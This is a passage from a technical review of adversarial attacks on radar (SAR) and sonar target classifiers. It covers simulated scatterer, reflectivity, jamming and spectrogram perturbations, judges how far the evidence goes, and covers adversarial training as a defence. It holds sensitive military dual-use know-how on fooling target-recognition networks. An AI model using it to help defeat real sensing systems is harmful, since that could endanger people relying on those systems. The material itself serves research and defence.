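With u = f cos φ and v = f sin φ, the response is A exp(−j4π(xu + yv)/c), a regular ripple across the grid of measurements. A reflector farther from the middle of the scene makes a finer ripple. An inverse Fourier transform calculates how much of each ripple the data contain, so it turns this one into a bright spot at position (x, y) in the image. A vehicle with many scatterers returns the sum of their responses, and the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the vehicle's image is a sum of spots.

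A spot would be a perfect point only if the radar measured every frequency from every angle. In their 2022 model of the MSTAR radar, Peng and colleagues use a 0.59 GHz band around 9.6 GHz and viewing angles spanning about 3 degrees. Each spot is roughly 0.25 m long in range and 0.31 m wide, while the pixels measure about 0.17 by 0.20 m. The core of every echo therefore covers more than one pixel, and the faint ripples around it, called sidelobes, extend farther.

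Each pixel combines all the measurements. The model radar takes 85 × 85 = 7,225 samples, each with a strength and a phase, which makes 14,450 numbers. The processor uses these to compute the brightness of 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. Because there are more pixels than measured numbers, almost no brightness pattern that an attacker might draw corresponds to any set of measurements. Most of the patterns that do would take thousands of reflectors, each positioned to within a small fraction of a wavelength.

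### Searching over scatterers

Physics-constrained attacks therefore search over descriptions of reflectors and use a model of the radar to work out the pixels. Peng and colleagues describe each scatterer with seven numbers: its strength, its two coordinates, its length, its orientation, and two more for how its echo varies with frequency and angle. The attack looks for the set of numbers Θ that maximises

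L(X + I(Θ)),

where X is the recorded image, I(Θ) is the simulated image of the scatterers and L is the classifier's loss. Three scatterers take 21 numbers, compared with the 7,744 pixel values that PGD can adjust.

Despite its restrictions, the search often succeeded. On the same eight networks and 1,000 MSTAR images as in the digital comparison, one scatterer fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1% and three 87.2%. With one scatterer, the rate ranged from 39.5% on MobileNetV2 to 67.3% on AlexNet.

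The networks that resisted PGD often did not resist added scatterers. At the matched budget, PGD fooled AConvNet on only 2.3% of images, but one added scatterer fooled it on 60.4%. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool with a scatterer, although PGD fooled it every time. A scatterer changes few pixels but can be as bright as the brightest part of the vehicle, whereas PGD at this budget shifts every pixel by less than a grey level. A defender therefore cannot infer robustness to one attack from robustness to the other, and training against scatterers is a separate problem from training against PGD.

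Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, used simulated reflectors on MSTAR images to test whether any conspicuous bright spot would confuse these networks. Four reflectors with optimised positions and orientations fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time, averaged over the ten vehicle types and many viewing angles. Four random ones with the same coverage of viewing angles fooled it 7.4% of the time, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation.

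The 2022 simulation by Peng and colleagues adds the brightness of the scatterers to the brightness of the recorded image, a shortcut that matters for everything built on the simulation. They justify it by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but the processor then takes magnitudes, which is not a linear step. If the vehicle contributes 0.6 to a pixel and the scatterer 0.3, the true result lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on their phases, whereas the simulation always gives 0.9. This makes little difference in dark parts of the image, but on the vehicle itself the simulation can brighten a pixel that the scatterer would actually darken.

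### What the attacker controls

In their 2024 study of attacks built from simulated data, Peng and colleagues divided physical attacks on SAR classifiers into two groups. One uses interference to reproduce a digital perturbation, and the other limits the perturbation to scatterers. Some researchers instead assume the attacker can control the target's surface. These attacks require very different capabilities, so a fooling rate means little unless the reader knows which capability the attacker needs.

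Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, assume that the attacker can place objects only on the target. The 2022 method can put a scatterer in the vehicle's radar shadow, the area behind it that radar waves hardly reach, where a real object would return almost no echo. The shadow also moves when the radar does. Ye and colleagues therefore added a term to the search that pulls scatterers back onto the target.

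Their attack succeeded much more often than the 2022 method in tests on nine classifiers and 100 images, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Before scoring, they removed every scatterer that lay off the target, and the older method was not designed to avoid such positions. The more useful result is that an attack can succeed without scatterers in impossible places, at least for a stationary target and a fixed viewing direction.

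In *SAR-PATT*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024) made the stronger assumption that the attacker can choose how strongly each part of a vehicle reflects. They used three-dimensional models of a car, a jeep and a van, and a ray tracer, which simulates radar beams bouncing off a model. They first computed changes to the individual reflection points, then looked for surface reflectivities that would reproduce those changes. The first step fooled six networks 99.02% of the time on the car and 77.14% on the jeep. After the second step, the rates were 97.87% and 67.02%. Some loss is unavoidable because one flat face of a model can contain several reflection points but has only one reflectivity.

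The paper calls the second set of results "physical world" results, but they come from a ray-tracing simulation. Luo and colleagues trained the classifiers on real MSTAR images plus simulated images of the car, jeep and van, and attacked only the simulated vehicles. A network trained this way might recognise those three partly by how simulated images look, and its weaknesses might then differ from those of a network trained on real images of cars.

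*SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, describes a related attack that shifts the target's surface values towards those of the surrounding ground. It reports an improvement over digital attacks of more than 30% on convolutional networks and more than 13% on transformers. But the shift mostly weakens the target's echo, so the attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary echo reduction. A classifier's failure to recognise a vehicle that has faded into the ground is not good evidence of an adversarial weakness.

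Other attackers transmit a signal. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes one that would dim part of a ship in the image. The system under attack is a detector, which has to find ships in a scene as well as label them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack raised the share of missed ships from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. The best of three earlier patch attacks raised the share of missed ships to 30.4%. However, Zhang, Qin and Wang used the ships' true locations to size and position their own patch and placed the others at random, so some of the advantage comes from better placement.

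They also produced the dimming by subtracting brightness from recorded images, and only "envisioned" a transmission that would do the same. Such a transmission would be difficult because, to halve a pixel's brightness, the signal must arrive with half the echo's amplitude and exactly the opposite phase. If the phase were random, the signal would instead increase the pixel's power by a quarter on average.

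In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who is already jamming a cognitive radar, which adapts to the signals it receives. The radar's classifier identifies which of ten types of jamming is present; it does not recognise targets. The attacker adds a small perturbation to the jamming so that the classifier gets the type wrong. Across nine networks, the average black-box success rate was 67.01%, compared with 56.65% for the best earlier method.

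Xing and colleagues also simulated the radar's matched filter, which concentrates the energy of any signal that resembles the transmitted pulse. In their example, the perturbation left the jamming's peak unchanged and raised the noise floor by 5.8 dB. They consider this increase within the tolerance of the radar's false-alarm control, but it nearly quadruples the noise power, and a defender could reasonably look for it.

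### How far the evidence goes

Many of these papers use the word "physical" for any perturbation whose parameters could describe something real, so readers can infer little from it about how the attack was tested. A simulation computes echoes with a formula or a ray tracer. Electromagnetic modelling also calculates how waves interact with an object's shape, so that its echo changes realistically with angle. A laboratory measurement uses a real radar on real objects under controlled conditions, and a field trial uses an operating radar on its usual platform.

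| Study | What the attacker controls | Data under attack | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | Added scatterers | Recorded SAR images | Simulation, with a formula for each echo |
| Ye and colleagues | Scatterers on the target | Recorded SAR images | Simulation, with the same formula |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Added reflectors | Recorded SAR images | Electromagnetic modelling of the reflectors |
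| Luo and colleagues | Surface reflectivity | Simulated SAR images | Simulation by ray tracing |
| Cui and colleagues | Surface reflectivity | Simulated SAR images | Simulation by ray tracing |
| Zhang, Qin and Wang | A signal that dims the target | Recorded SAR images | Editing of images only |
| Xing and colleagues | A perturbation of its own jamming | Simulated radar signals | Simulated transmission and reception |

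None of the seven was tested in a laboratory or in the field. The same seems to be true of the whole SAR literature. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system and that the literature contains no validated flight test. Their review covers only SAR, so it does not show whether anyone has tested attacks on range profiles or micro-Doppler with real equipment.

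Their own study comes closest to measurement. Its reflector model adds up fifteen paths by which a wave can bounce off one, two or three plates before returning, and it builds on a 1995 model whose predictions closely matched real measurements. This supports the simulated echo of a reflector standing alone, but not the combined echo of reflector and vehicle, because the simulation ignores waves that bounce between the two and does not check whether the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector.

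Lemeire and colleagues also had to assume the strength of the reflectors, because MSTAR images have no absolute scale from which to calculate how bright a real reflector would appear beside a real tank. They set the reflector's peak brightness at half the average maximum brightness of the targets. This choice is reasonable, but the fooling rates depend on it, and only a measurement could check it.

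### Unknown angles and repeated looks

Most scatterer attacks assume that the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues measured how much the fooling rate depends on this assumption. With a known viewing angle, a single reflector had a fooling rate as high as 99.2%, although they tested each perturbation on the same image used to compute it. When the angle was uncertain by up to 45 degrees in each direction, the rate fell to 47.3%.

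An attacker who doesn't know the angle needs more reflectors. Three gave 40.7%, four gave the 69.1% reported above, and eight gave 82.2%. The 69.1% rate still depends on the attacker having full access to the classifier, the radar's technical specifications, and radar images of the same vehicle in the same scene at intervals of about 10 degrees all the way round. With images only every 90 degrees, the rate was 37.0%.

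Luo and colleagues also found that the fooling rate changed little when they moved the simulated radar between 19 and 27 degrees and rotated the vehicles through a full circle. Eight degrees is a narrow range for the radar, however, and they list attacks that succeed from multiple views as future work.

A radar can look at the same target more than once. If each look had an independent 69.1% chance of error, all three of three looks would be wrong 33% of the time (0.691³). Real looks are not independent, and two taken a degree apart will often fail together. An attacker would therefore fool all three looks more than 33% of the time in a quick series of similar views, and presumably closer to 33% of the time when the views are widely spaced. The wrong labels may also differ between looks, and a defence can check for this.

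For similar reasons, Cui and colleagues dismiss scatterer attacks computed from one still image as "pseudo physics". Such attacks do not model how the perturbation changes as the target moves. The criticism is fair, though it applies less to Lemeire and colleagues' attack, which averages over many views. Cui and colleagues' alternative is itself a simulation.

### Sensor mode, position and scaling

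The spot a scatterer makes depends on the radar as well as the object. Halving the bandwidth doubles the spot's length in range, and changing the polarisation (the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates) alters how strongly different shapes reflect. Lemeire and colleagues assume one imaging mode and one polarisation, both known to the attacker. They point out that their method could handle others, but the attacker would still have to know which to prepare for, which is harder if the radar switches modes.

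Misplacing a reflector by one pixel, about 17 cm in range, visibly moves its spot in the image, but a much smaller error can change the phase of its echo. At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is 3.1 cm, so moving a reflector 8 mm towards the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the sign of its echo. If the reflector shares a resolution cell with a bright part of the vehicle, an echo that added to the vehicle's now subtracts from it. This affects on-target attacks most, because they put scatterers where the vehicle is bright. A reflector alone in a dark part of the scene can move by 8 mm with no visible effect.

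Lemeire and colleagues add that their reflectors need precise positions and orientations, and that the best positions may obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or sensors. The arrangement is also no longer optimal if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

Image scaling can help or hinder the attacker. Processors usually divide a SAR image by its brightest pixel, so an object brighter than anything on the vehicle makes the whole vehicle look dimmer. Peng and colleagues exclude this effect from their main results by keeping every scatterer no brighter than the target's strongest point and cutting off pixel values above the maximum. In a separate test on 100 images, they let the scatterer be brighter than that point. An excess of 0.5 dB, which would dim the rest of the image by about 6%, raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%, and an excess of 1.5 dB raised it to 79.3%.

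That is a large effect for such mild dimming, and it suggests that part of the weakness lies in the scaling rule. A system that scaled its images to a fixed reference level would not dim the vehicle in this way, so fooling rates that rely on the dimming would not apply to it. The scaling rule can also work against an attacker who computes a perturbation at one scale, because an unrelated bright object in the scene may change that scale.

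### Does tolerance to error answer these objections?

Peng and colleagues tested how the fooling rate of their single-scatterer attack on AConvNet changes when the scatterer differs from its design. Changing how the echo varied with frequency or angle made no difference. Making the scatterer much brighter, much dimmer or much longer lowered the rate, and so did moving it. Shifts in range lowered the rate more than shifts in cross-range. They concluded that an attacker would have some room for error.

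This counts in the attack's favour, since a perturbation that failed at the slightest error would hardly be worth defending against. But they report that performance was stable only "within a relatively narrow range", and they tested only one network and one scatterer. They also altered the scatterer inside the same simulation that had produced it. That simulation adds brightness and ignores relative phase, so it could not have shown the reversal caused by an 8 mm shift, even if a real image would be sensitive to it. The test also kept the radar's viewing angle fixed, and Lemeire and colleagues later found the largest loss when that angle changed.

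The robustness tests by Xing and colleagues have a similar limit. Their perturbed jamming kept a 100% success rate under simulated timing shifts and phase rotations, but they had optimised it against those same two distortions. They also chose the 256 test signals because the attack already worked on them. They did not model echoes arriving by several routes or the full effect of fast-moving platforms. Each perturbation took about 0.8 seconds to compute, but they say electronic warfare can require a response within microseconds. They plan to test the method over the air with real radio equipment.

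## Perturbing sonar data

Far fewer researchers have attacked sonar classifiers than radar classifiers. Most published results come from two 2023 studies that altered recorded data, one for passive sonar and one for side-scan sonar. A 2024 study instead simulated sound travelling through water. At sea, an attacker would have to change the sound that reaches a passive sonar's hydrophone or the echoes that reach a side-scan sonar.

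### From ship noise to a mel spectrogram

A ship's machinery and propellers produce steady tones, mostly at low frequencies, along with broadband noise. In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned recordings of these sounds into mel spectrograms and attacked the networks that classify them. They believe they were the first to use adversarial attacks in this field.

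They reduced each recording to 16,000 samples per second, which keeps frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and cut it into five-second segments. A Fourier transform of each short window gives the strength and phase of every frequency, and the next step discards the phase. A bank of 128 triangular filters then adds up neighbouring frequencies to form mel bands. A common version of the mel scale converts a frequency f in hertz to

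m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700),

and spaces the bands evenly in m. With 128 bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands are about 14 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and about 170 Hz apart at the top, so the spectrogram keeps most detail where the machinery tones are. Classifiers usually take the logarithm of each band's energy and scale the values to a fixed mean and spread.

Each segment becomes a grid of 512 time steps by 128 bands, or 65,536 numbers. The attacker in this study can change every one of them.

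### Attacks on ship classifiers

Feng and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and two transformers, STM and UATRT. Convolutional networks build their output from small local patterns. For the attacks, they used PGD and its one-step predecessor, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method). Both attacks were white-box and untargeted.

The table gives percentage accuracy on 433 test segments from ShipsEar in five classes, one of which is background noise. Every network scored above 90% without an attack.

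| Attack and step size α | ResNet | DenseNet | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.03 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 0 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 23.3 | 8.1 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 53.6 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 0 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 0 |
| PGD, 0.04 | 12.2 | 3.5 | 19.9 | 0 |
| PGD, 0.06 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0 |

FGSM takes a single step, so α is the whole change to each cell. The total change in PGD also depends on the budget, but Feng and colleagues report similar signal-to-noise ratios for the two attacks at the same α, so the total changes were probably similar in size.

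On DeepShip, PGD at 0.06 cut the accuracy of three networks from at least 78% to nearly 0%, and that of STM, which also started at 78% or more, to about 15%. Under attack, all four networks labelled many tankers as cargo ships, a mistake some of them also made on clean data. In examples from ShipsEar at α = 0.06, ResNet mistook segments from the fishing-boat and ocean-liner classes for background noise. This error would matter more to a defender than confusing two types of ship, because it means missing the ship altogether.

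The clean scores are probably too high, because Feng and colleagues split the data by segment, so pieces of one recording could fall in both the training and test sets. But a network whose score drops to 0% under attack is vulnerable whatever its clean score.

Feng and colleagues' claim that the changes are imperceptible is weaker. They base it on how alike the spectrograms look up to α = 0.06 and on signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 14 to 25 dB, at which they consider the changes inaudible. But they calculated those ratios from spectrogram values, and hiss 20 dB below a recording is usually easy to hear. The ratios also look wrong. FGSM changes every spectrogram cell by α, so raising α from 0.01 to 0.06 should lower the ratio by 20 log₁₀ 6, or 15.6 dB, but for ResNet it fell by only 7.6 dB.

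### Do some features and scalings resist attack?

Feng and colleagues suggest two simple ways to make a classifier more robust, though neither is well supported. One is to scale the spectrogram to a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5. The other is to replace mel spectrograms with a related feature, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

The scaling result is largely a matter of units. If the levels in a set of spectrograms have a standard deviation of 10 dB, then after scaling to a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.03 corresponds to 0.3 dB, or about 3.5% in amplitude. After scaling to 0.5, it corresponds to 0.6 dB, or about 7%. The same α therefore allows twice as large a change to the sound, so the classifier does worse. Scaling to a standard deviation of 10 would make almost any network look robust by this measure, but it would make no difference to an attacker who works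 with real sound.

The same problem affects the comparison between networks, because the convolutional networks used a standard deviation of 1 and the transformers 0.5. Feng and colleagues conclude that small perturbations hurt transformers more than convolutional networks. A fairer comparison would compare a transformer at α = 0.01 with a convolutional network at 0.02. At those settings, UATRT scores 8.1% and DenseNet 12.0%, a small difference, although ResNet is still well ahead at 53.6%.

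MFCCs come from applying a discrete cosine transform to the logarithms of the mel bands, which represents each time step as a sum of broad and fine patterns across frequency. With MFCCs, three of the networks reached about 92% accuracy on clean data, and STM reached nearly 90%. MFCCs did better than mel spectrograms under attack, particularly below α = 0.04, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the transform compressing the perturbation.

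Here too, the same α describes different changes for mel bands and MFCCs. Raising all 128 mel bands by 0.03 makes the whole time step slightly louder. In an energy-preserving version of the transform, that change goes into a single coefficient and has size 0.03 × √128, or about 0.34. An attacker limited to 0.03 per mel band can make this change, but one limited to 0.03 per MFCC can change that coefficient by only 0.03. A fair test would limit the size of the change to the sound itself, then compute both features from the altered sound. In any case, the advantage of MFCCs fades by α = 0.06, where accuracy with them was below 20% for the convolutional networks and below 30% for the transformers, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes.

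STM's accuracy under PGD barely changes between α = 0.02 and 0.06, a difference of 11 segments out of 433. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the resilience of a pure transformer, but an untargeted attack should drive accuracy towards zero as the budget grows, because any wrong label counts as a success. A plateau near 20% more likely means that the attack is no longer finding effective perturbations. The gradient may have become too flat or too erratic to follow, or the network may give nearly everything one label, which is correct for about a fifth of the segments.

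This would happen only if the gradients vanished or pointed in directions that don't help the attack. Small gradients alone would not cause it, since FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. Researchers could check by running PGD for more steps with a different loss, or by testing STM on perturbations made for UATRT. Until they do, STM's 19% is weak evidence of robustness.

### From the spectrogram back to the water

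All of these are digital attacks and, as with micro-Doppler, an edited spectrogram may not correspond to any real signal.

The discarded phase is one obstacle to making the same change with real sound, because sounds, like radar echoes, add according to their phases. Suppose the added sound has 3.5% of the amplitude of the ship's sound at some frequency. The level rises by 0.3 dB if the two are in step, falls by 0.3 dB if they are exactly out of step, and changes by less than 0.01 dB if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. The hiss in ship noise is random, so an attacker cannot predict its phase and therefore cannot choose between these outcomes.

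Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, simulated an attack in which a separate source adds sound to a submarine's so that a detector's network fails to recognise the submarine. They used the wave equation to calculate what the detector would receive, and report effective perturbations for several networks and physical conditions, with nearly imperceptible changes to the spectrogram. This is the closest sonar equivalent to the simulated scatterer attacks on radar, and it shows that passing through an idealised body of water does not by itself prevent an attack.

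The idealised setup favours the attacker, though. The simulated water is two-dimensional and far from the surface and the seabed, so sound reaches the detector without reflections. The calculation also requires knowing the submarine's own signal, the positions of both sources and the detector, and the network. Bassett and colleagues did examine environmental noise, but a real sea adds several other difficulties.

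Reflections are probably the most serious problem. *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021) explains that sound reflects from the surface, the bottom and objects in the water, and bends where the speed of sound changes, so several copies of it arrive by different routes. This is called multipath propagation. If one route is 15 m longer than another, its copy arrives 10 ms later, and the two copies reinforce and cancel each other in a pattern that repeats every 100 Hz. The pattern is also unstable, because surface waves can easily change the difference in path length. At 5,000 Hz the wavelength is 30 cm, so a change of 15 cm is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation.

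Higher frequencies also fade faster with distance, so a perturbation that depends on them weakens sooner. If the added sound and the ship's sound come from different places, their relative strength at the hydrophone changes as either source moves.

Ambient noise is a less certain protection because its random changes largely cancel out in the classifier's score. But it also changes the phase of the total sound in each cell, which makes the effect of a faint added sound harder to predict.

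Many sonars use an array of hydrophones, and sound from a given direction reaches each one at a slightly different time. For two hydrophones 1.5 m apart and a source 30 degrees off the perpendicular, the difference is 1.5 m × sin 30° / 1,500 m/s, or 0.5 ms. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) argues that a genuine target's phase differences between channels should fit a possible direction, and that its tones should persist and its harmonics change together. An added sound from elsewhere would have different delays, and an array steered towards the ship would weaken it. A source right beside the ship would have nearly the same direction, so an array makes the attack harder but not impossible.

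These obstacles affect classifiers too. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) reports that the same ship sounds different at different ranges, and that accuracy can drop by ten percentage points or more when the range or the shape of the seabed changes. An attacker may find it easier to fool a classifier that ordinary propagation already confuses. An operator would also find it hard to tell an attack from errors caused by poor conditions at sea.

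### Side-scan sonar and the Lambertian model

The main attack on side-scan sonar works on images and builds in a simple model of reflection. A Lambertian surface is a matt one, whose echo strength depends on the angle at which the sound arrives. Lei, Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDNet*, write the brightness of a side-scan image as

I = ρ × cos θ × L,

where ρ is the reflectivity of the seabed, θ is the angle between the incoming sound and the perpendicular to the surface, and L accounts for losses along the path. The cosine appears because a slanting beam spreads over a larger area. At 60 degrees it covers twice the area that it would head-on, so each patch receives half the energy.

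Small slopes can therefore change the brightness a great deal. In the surveys that Lei and colleagues used, the sonar's height above the seabed was a tenth of its range. At the far edge of the image, sound meets a flat seabed at about 84 degrees from the perpendicular, an angle whose cosine is 0.10. Tilting the surface 5 degrees towards the sonar raises the cosine to 0.19 and nearly doubles the brightness.

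*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) introduces an attack called LASA that factors a recorded image into three such parameters. It adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the classifier's error and rebuilds the image from them. The chain rule supplies that direction. For reflectivity it is

∂Loss/∂ρ = ∂Loss/∂I × cos θ × L,

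so the same change in reflectivity has more effect where the seabed faces the sonar and the path loss is small. The perturbation then follows the natural shading of the image, which ordinary pixel attacks ignore.

On a purpose-built data set with three classes, the one-step version of LASA reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy to 7.31%, and the iterative version reduced it to 0.00%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97.03% of the time. The paper describes these results as far beyond those of existing methods, which Aubard and colleagues identify as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. PGD normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to near zero at ordinary perturbation budgets, so the size of LASA's lead presumably depends on the budgets chosen.

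The paper also describes retraining the classifier on LASA's examples. According to the abstract, this made the classifier more robust, but the abstract does not give the size of the gain. Without that figure or a test against other attacks, a defender cannot tell how much the retraining would help.

LASA uses a physical model, but this does not guarantee that its perturbations are physically possible. If the attacker can freely change ρ at a visible pixel, that pixel can take any brightness, so the Lambertian formula alone rules out almost no perturbations. A realistic perturbation would also need reflectivities that real materials have, slopes that fit together into a surface, and acoustic shadows that match that surface. Path loss depends mainly on range, so Lei and colleagues force it to be the same for all points at the same range. An object on the seabed has no obvious way to change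 path loss.

The factors are also hard to check. One brightness value cannot determine three unknowns, and a dark patch that faces the sonar can look just like a bright patch that slopes away. Lei and colleagues note that no public ground truth exists for any of the three, so they tested their decomposition indirectly, by using it to predict shadows. The predictions matched hand-drawn shadows well, with 92.64% overlap, but the rebuilt images still differed noticeably from the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical. A perturbation smaller than the model's error may be lost when it is reproduced on the real seabed. Side-scan images also depend strongly on the viewing direction, so a second pass along a different track would change the shading on which the perturbation relies.

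### How much evidence there is

In their 2024 survey, Aubard and colleagues counted four papers on adversarial attacks in sonar and none on neural network verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly. Two of the four are the 2023 attacks. The others, *ROSAR* by Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) and *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), are mainly about making object detectors more robust. The survey leaves out the simulation by Bassett and colleagues, which would bring the total to five. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had listed fourteen attack studies on SAR images alone.

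No one appears to have published an in-water demonstration of an attack on a sonar classifier, or any new attack on one in 2025 or 2026. Navies may have done such work without publishing it. Radar also lacks field demonstrations, but radar researchers have simulated many kinds of physical attack and begun to test defences against them. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), for example, tests a defence against added scatterers.

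A keyword count would overstate the amount of research on adversarial perturbations in sonar, because some papers use "adversarial" in a different sense. In *Surface and underwater target classification under limited sample* (2025), "adversarial training" means teaching a network to rely on features that simulated and real data share, not to resist an attacker.

The published sonar attacks also leave out the case that matters most for a classifier aboard a ship, in which the attacker has no access to the model. Feng and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, so their results do not show whether a perturbation would transfer to another ship classifier. The side-scan results come from the researchers' own data set, and side-scan sonar has no common benchmark for comparing methods, as radar has in MSTAR.

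The shortage of realistic attacks also hinders defenders. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) points out that adversarial training needs representative examples of attacks, which are difficult to generate for underwater sound.

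## Adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to make the classifier mislabel it, then adjusts the classifier to label the perturbed image correctly. On MSTAR, this can raise accuracy under PGD attack from almost zero to about 80%, but the protection extends only slightly beyond the kind of perturbation used in training.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

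min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

E is the average over the training images, and f(x + δ; θ) stands for the class scores that a network with weights θ gives to the perturbed image. The inner maximum describes the attacker, who picks the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget. The outer minimum describes the defender, who picks the weights that make this worst case as mild as possible. A training step deals with the two in turn:

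1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image to raise the loss. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe and colleagues use ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where η sets the size of the move.

The program then discards the perturbed images. The weights have changed, so the next batch needs perturbations that exploit the new ones.

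In the linear classifier described earlier, the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A pixel that raises the score by g per unit of weight also lets the attacker lower it by ε per unit, so the pixel is worth using only if g is larger than ε. Adversarial training therefore removes the many faint cues that an attacker can reverse within the budget and keeps the few strong ones.

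Neural networks have no such formula, and PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Training lowers the loss on the perturbations that PGD finds, so it doesn't guarantee robustness even within the budget. The objective places no requirement on perturbations outside the budget. A network that classifies an image correctly when every pixel changes by 8/255 may misclassify it when fifty pixels change by 100/255.

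### Training against pixels or against scatterers

Peng and colleagues tested this limit in their 2022 study. They trained three versions of AConvNet, the small network designed for SAR: one normally, one on PGD examples, and one on images with three simulated scatterers added. They then attacked each version with PGD at 4/255 and with one, two or three scatterers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

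| Attack | No defence | PGD training | Scatterer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 19.3 | 62.5 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |

(The top row seems to come from the full test set, and the others from the 1,000 images that all eight undefended networks had classified correctly. This slightly favours the undefended network, since a defended one may get some of those images wrong before any attack.)

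PGD training more than doubled accuracy under PGD and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. It had no meaningful effect against one scatterer, since the difference between 39.6% and 39.3% is three images in a thousand. Scatterer training doubled accuracy under one scatterer and lowered clean accuracy even less, but it reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.9% with no defence to 13.4%.

The sizes of the perturbations explain much of this. One scatterer puts nearly all its energy into about 50 of the 7,744 pixels and changes them by roughly 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 times the 4/255 limit on PGD's change to any pixel, so PGD training never includes changes that large. Scatterer training lacks the small, widespread changes that PGD makes, because it leaves about 99% of each image almost unchanged.

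A linear example suggests why scatterer training made PGD more effective. Suppose two vehicles differ in brightness by 0.5 at 50 pixels, and by an average of 0.01 over the whole image. A concentrated classifier puts a weight of 1 on each of those 50 pixels. A spread-out classifier divides the same total weight equally among all 7,744 pixels, or about 0.0065 each. If the decision boundary is halfway between the vehicles, the concentrated classifier has a margin of 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 and the spread-out one has a margin of 50 × 0.005 = 0.25.

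PGD at 4/255 shifts either score by 50 × 4/255, or about 0.8, which hardly affects the concentrated classifier but easily defeats the spread-out one. A scatterer that changes 50 pixels by 0.4 can shift the concentrated classifier's score by 20, enough to defeat it, but shifts the spread-out classifier's score by only 0.13. Training against scatterers discourages a classifier from depending on any one small area. The classifier can use faint, widespread cues instead, but those are the cues PGD reverses most easily. AConvNet is not linear, and Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation. The explanation also predicts that PGD training makes scatterers more effective, which the table does not show.

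The obvious remedy is to train on both attacks. For each image, the program would compute a PGD perturbation and a set of scatterers, and keep whichever raised the loss more. Neither Peng and colleagues nor the researchers behind the later SAR studies discussed below tried this. If the linear example generalises, a network trained this way would resist each attack less well than a network trained on that attack alone, though it might still do far better than 13.4% or 39.3% against the attack it resists less well.

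Even against scatterers, the defence is only partly successful. After training on three scatterers, the network still classified fewer than half the images correctly when three were present. To save time, Peng and colleagues trained against a much less thorough search than the one they used in the test, so a stronger training attack might improve accuracy somewhat. A larger network might also help, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that adversarial training often needs wider or deeper networks. Adversarial training did lower the network's confidence in its wrong answers, from 86.5% to 71.6% with one scatterer and from 91.0% to 80.7% with three.

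Because the simulation ignored phase, the training scatterers could only make pixels brighter. Real scatterers can also darken parts of the vehicle, but the network never trained on examples of this.

### Results at the usual budget

The most recent results for PGD training on MSTAR come from Wickramasinghe and colleagues, who trained three networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice that of the 2022 experiment. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy before any compression, both without an attack and under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget.

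| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, PGD | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6 | 75.7 | 54.5 | 42.4 |
| AlexNet | 92.3 | 75.4 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Two-Stream | 94.8 | 83.8 | 52.1 | 41.8 |

Clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness here. Attn-CNN has the highest clean accuracy on MSTAR, but Two-Stream is eight points more accurate under attack.

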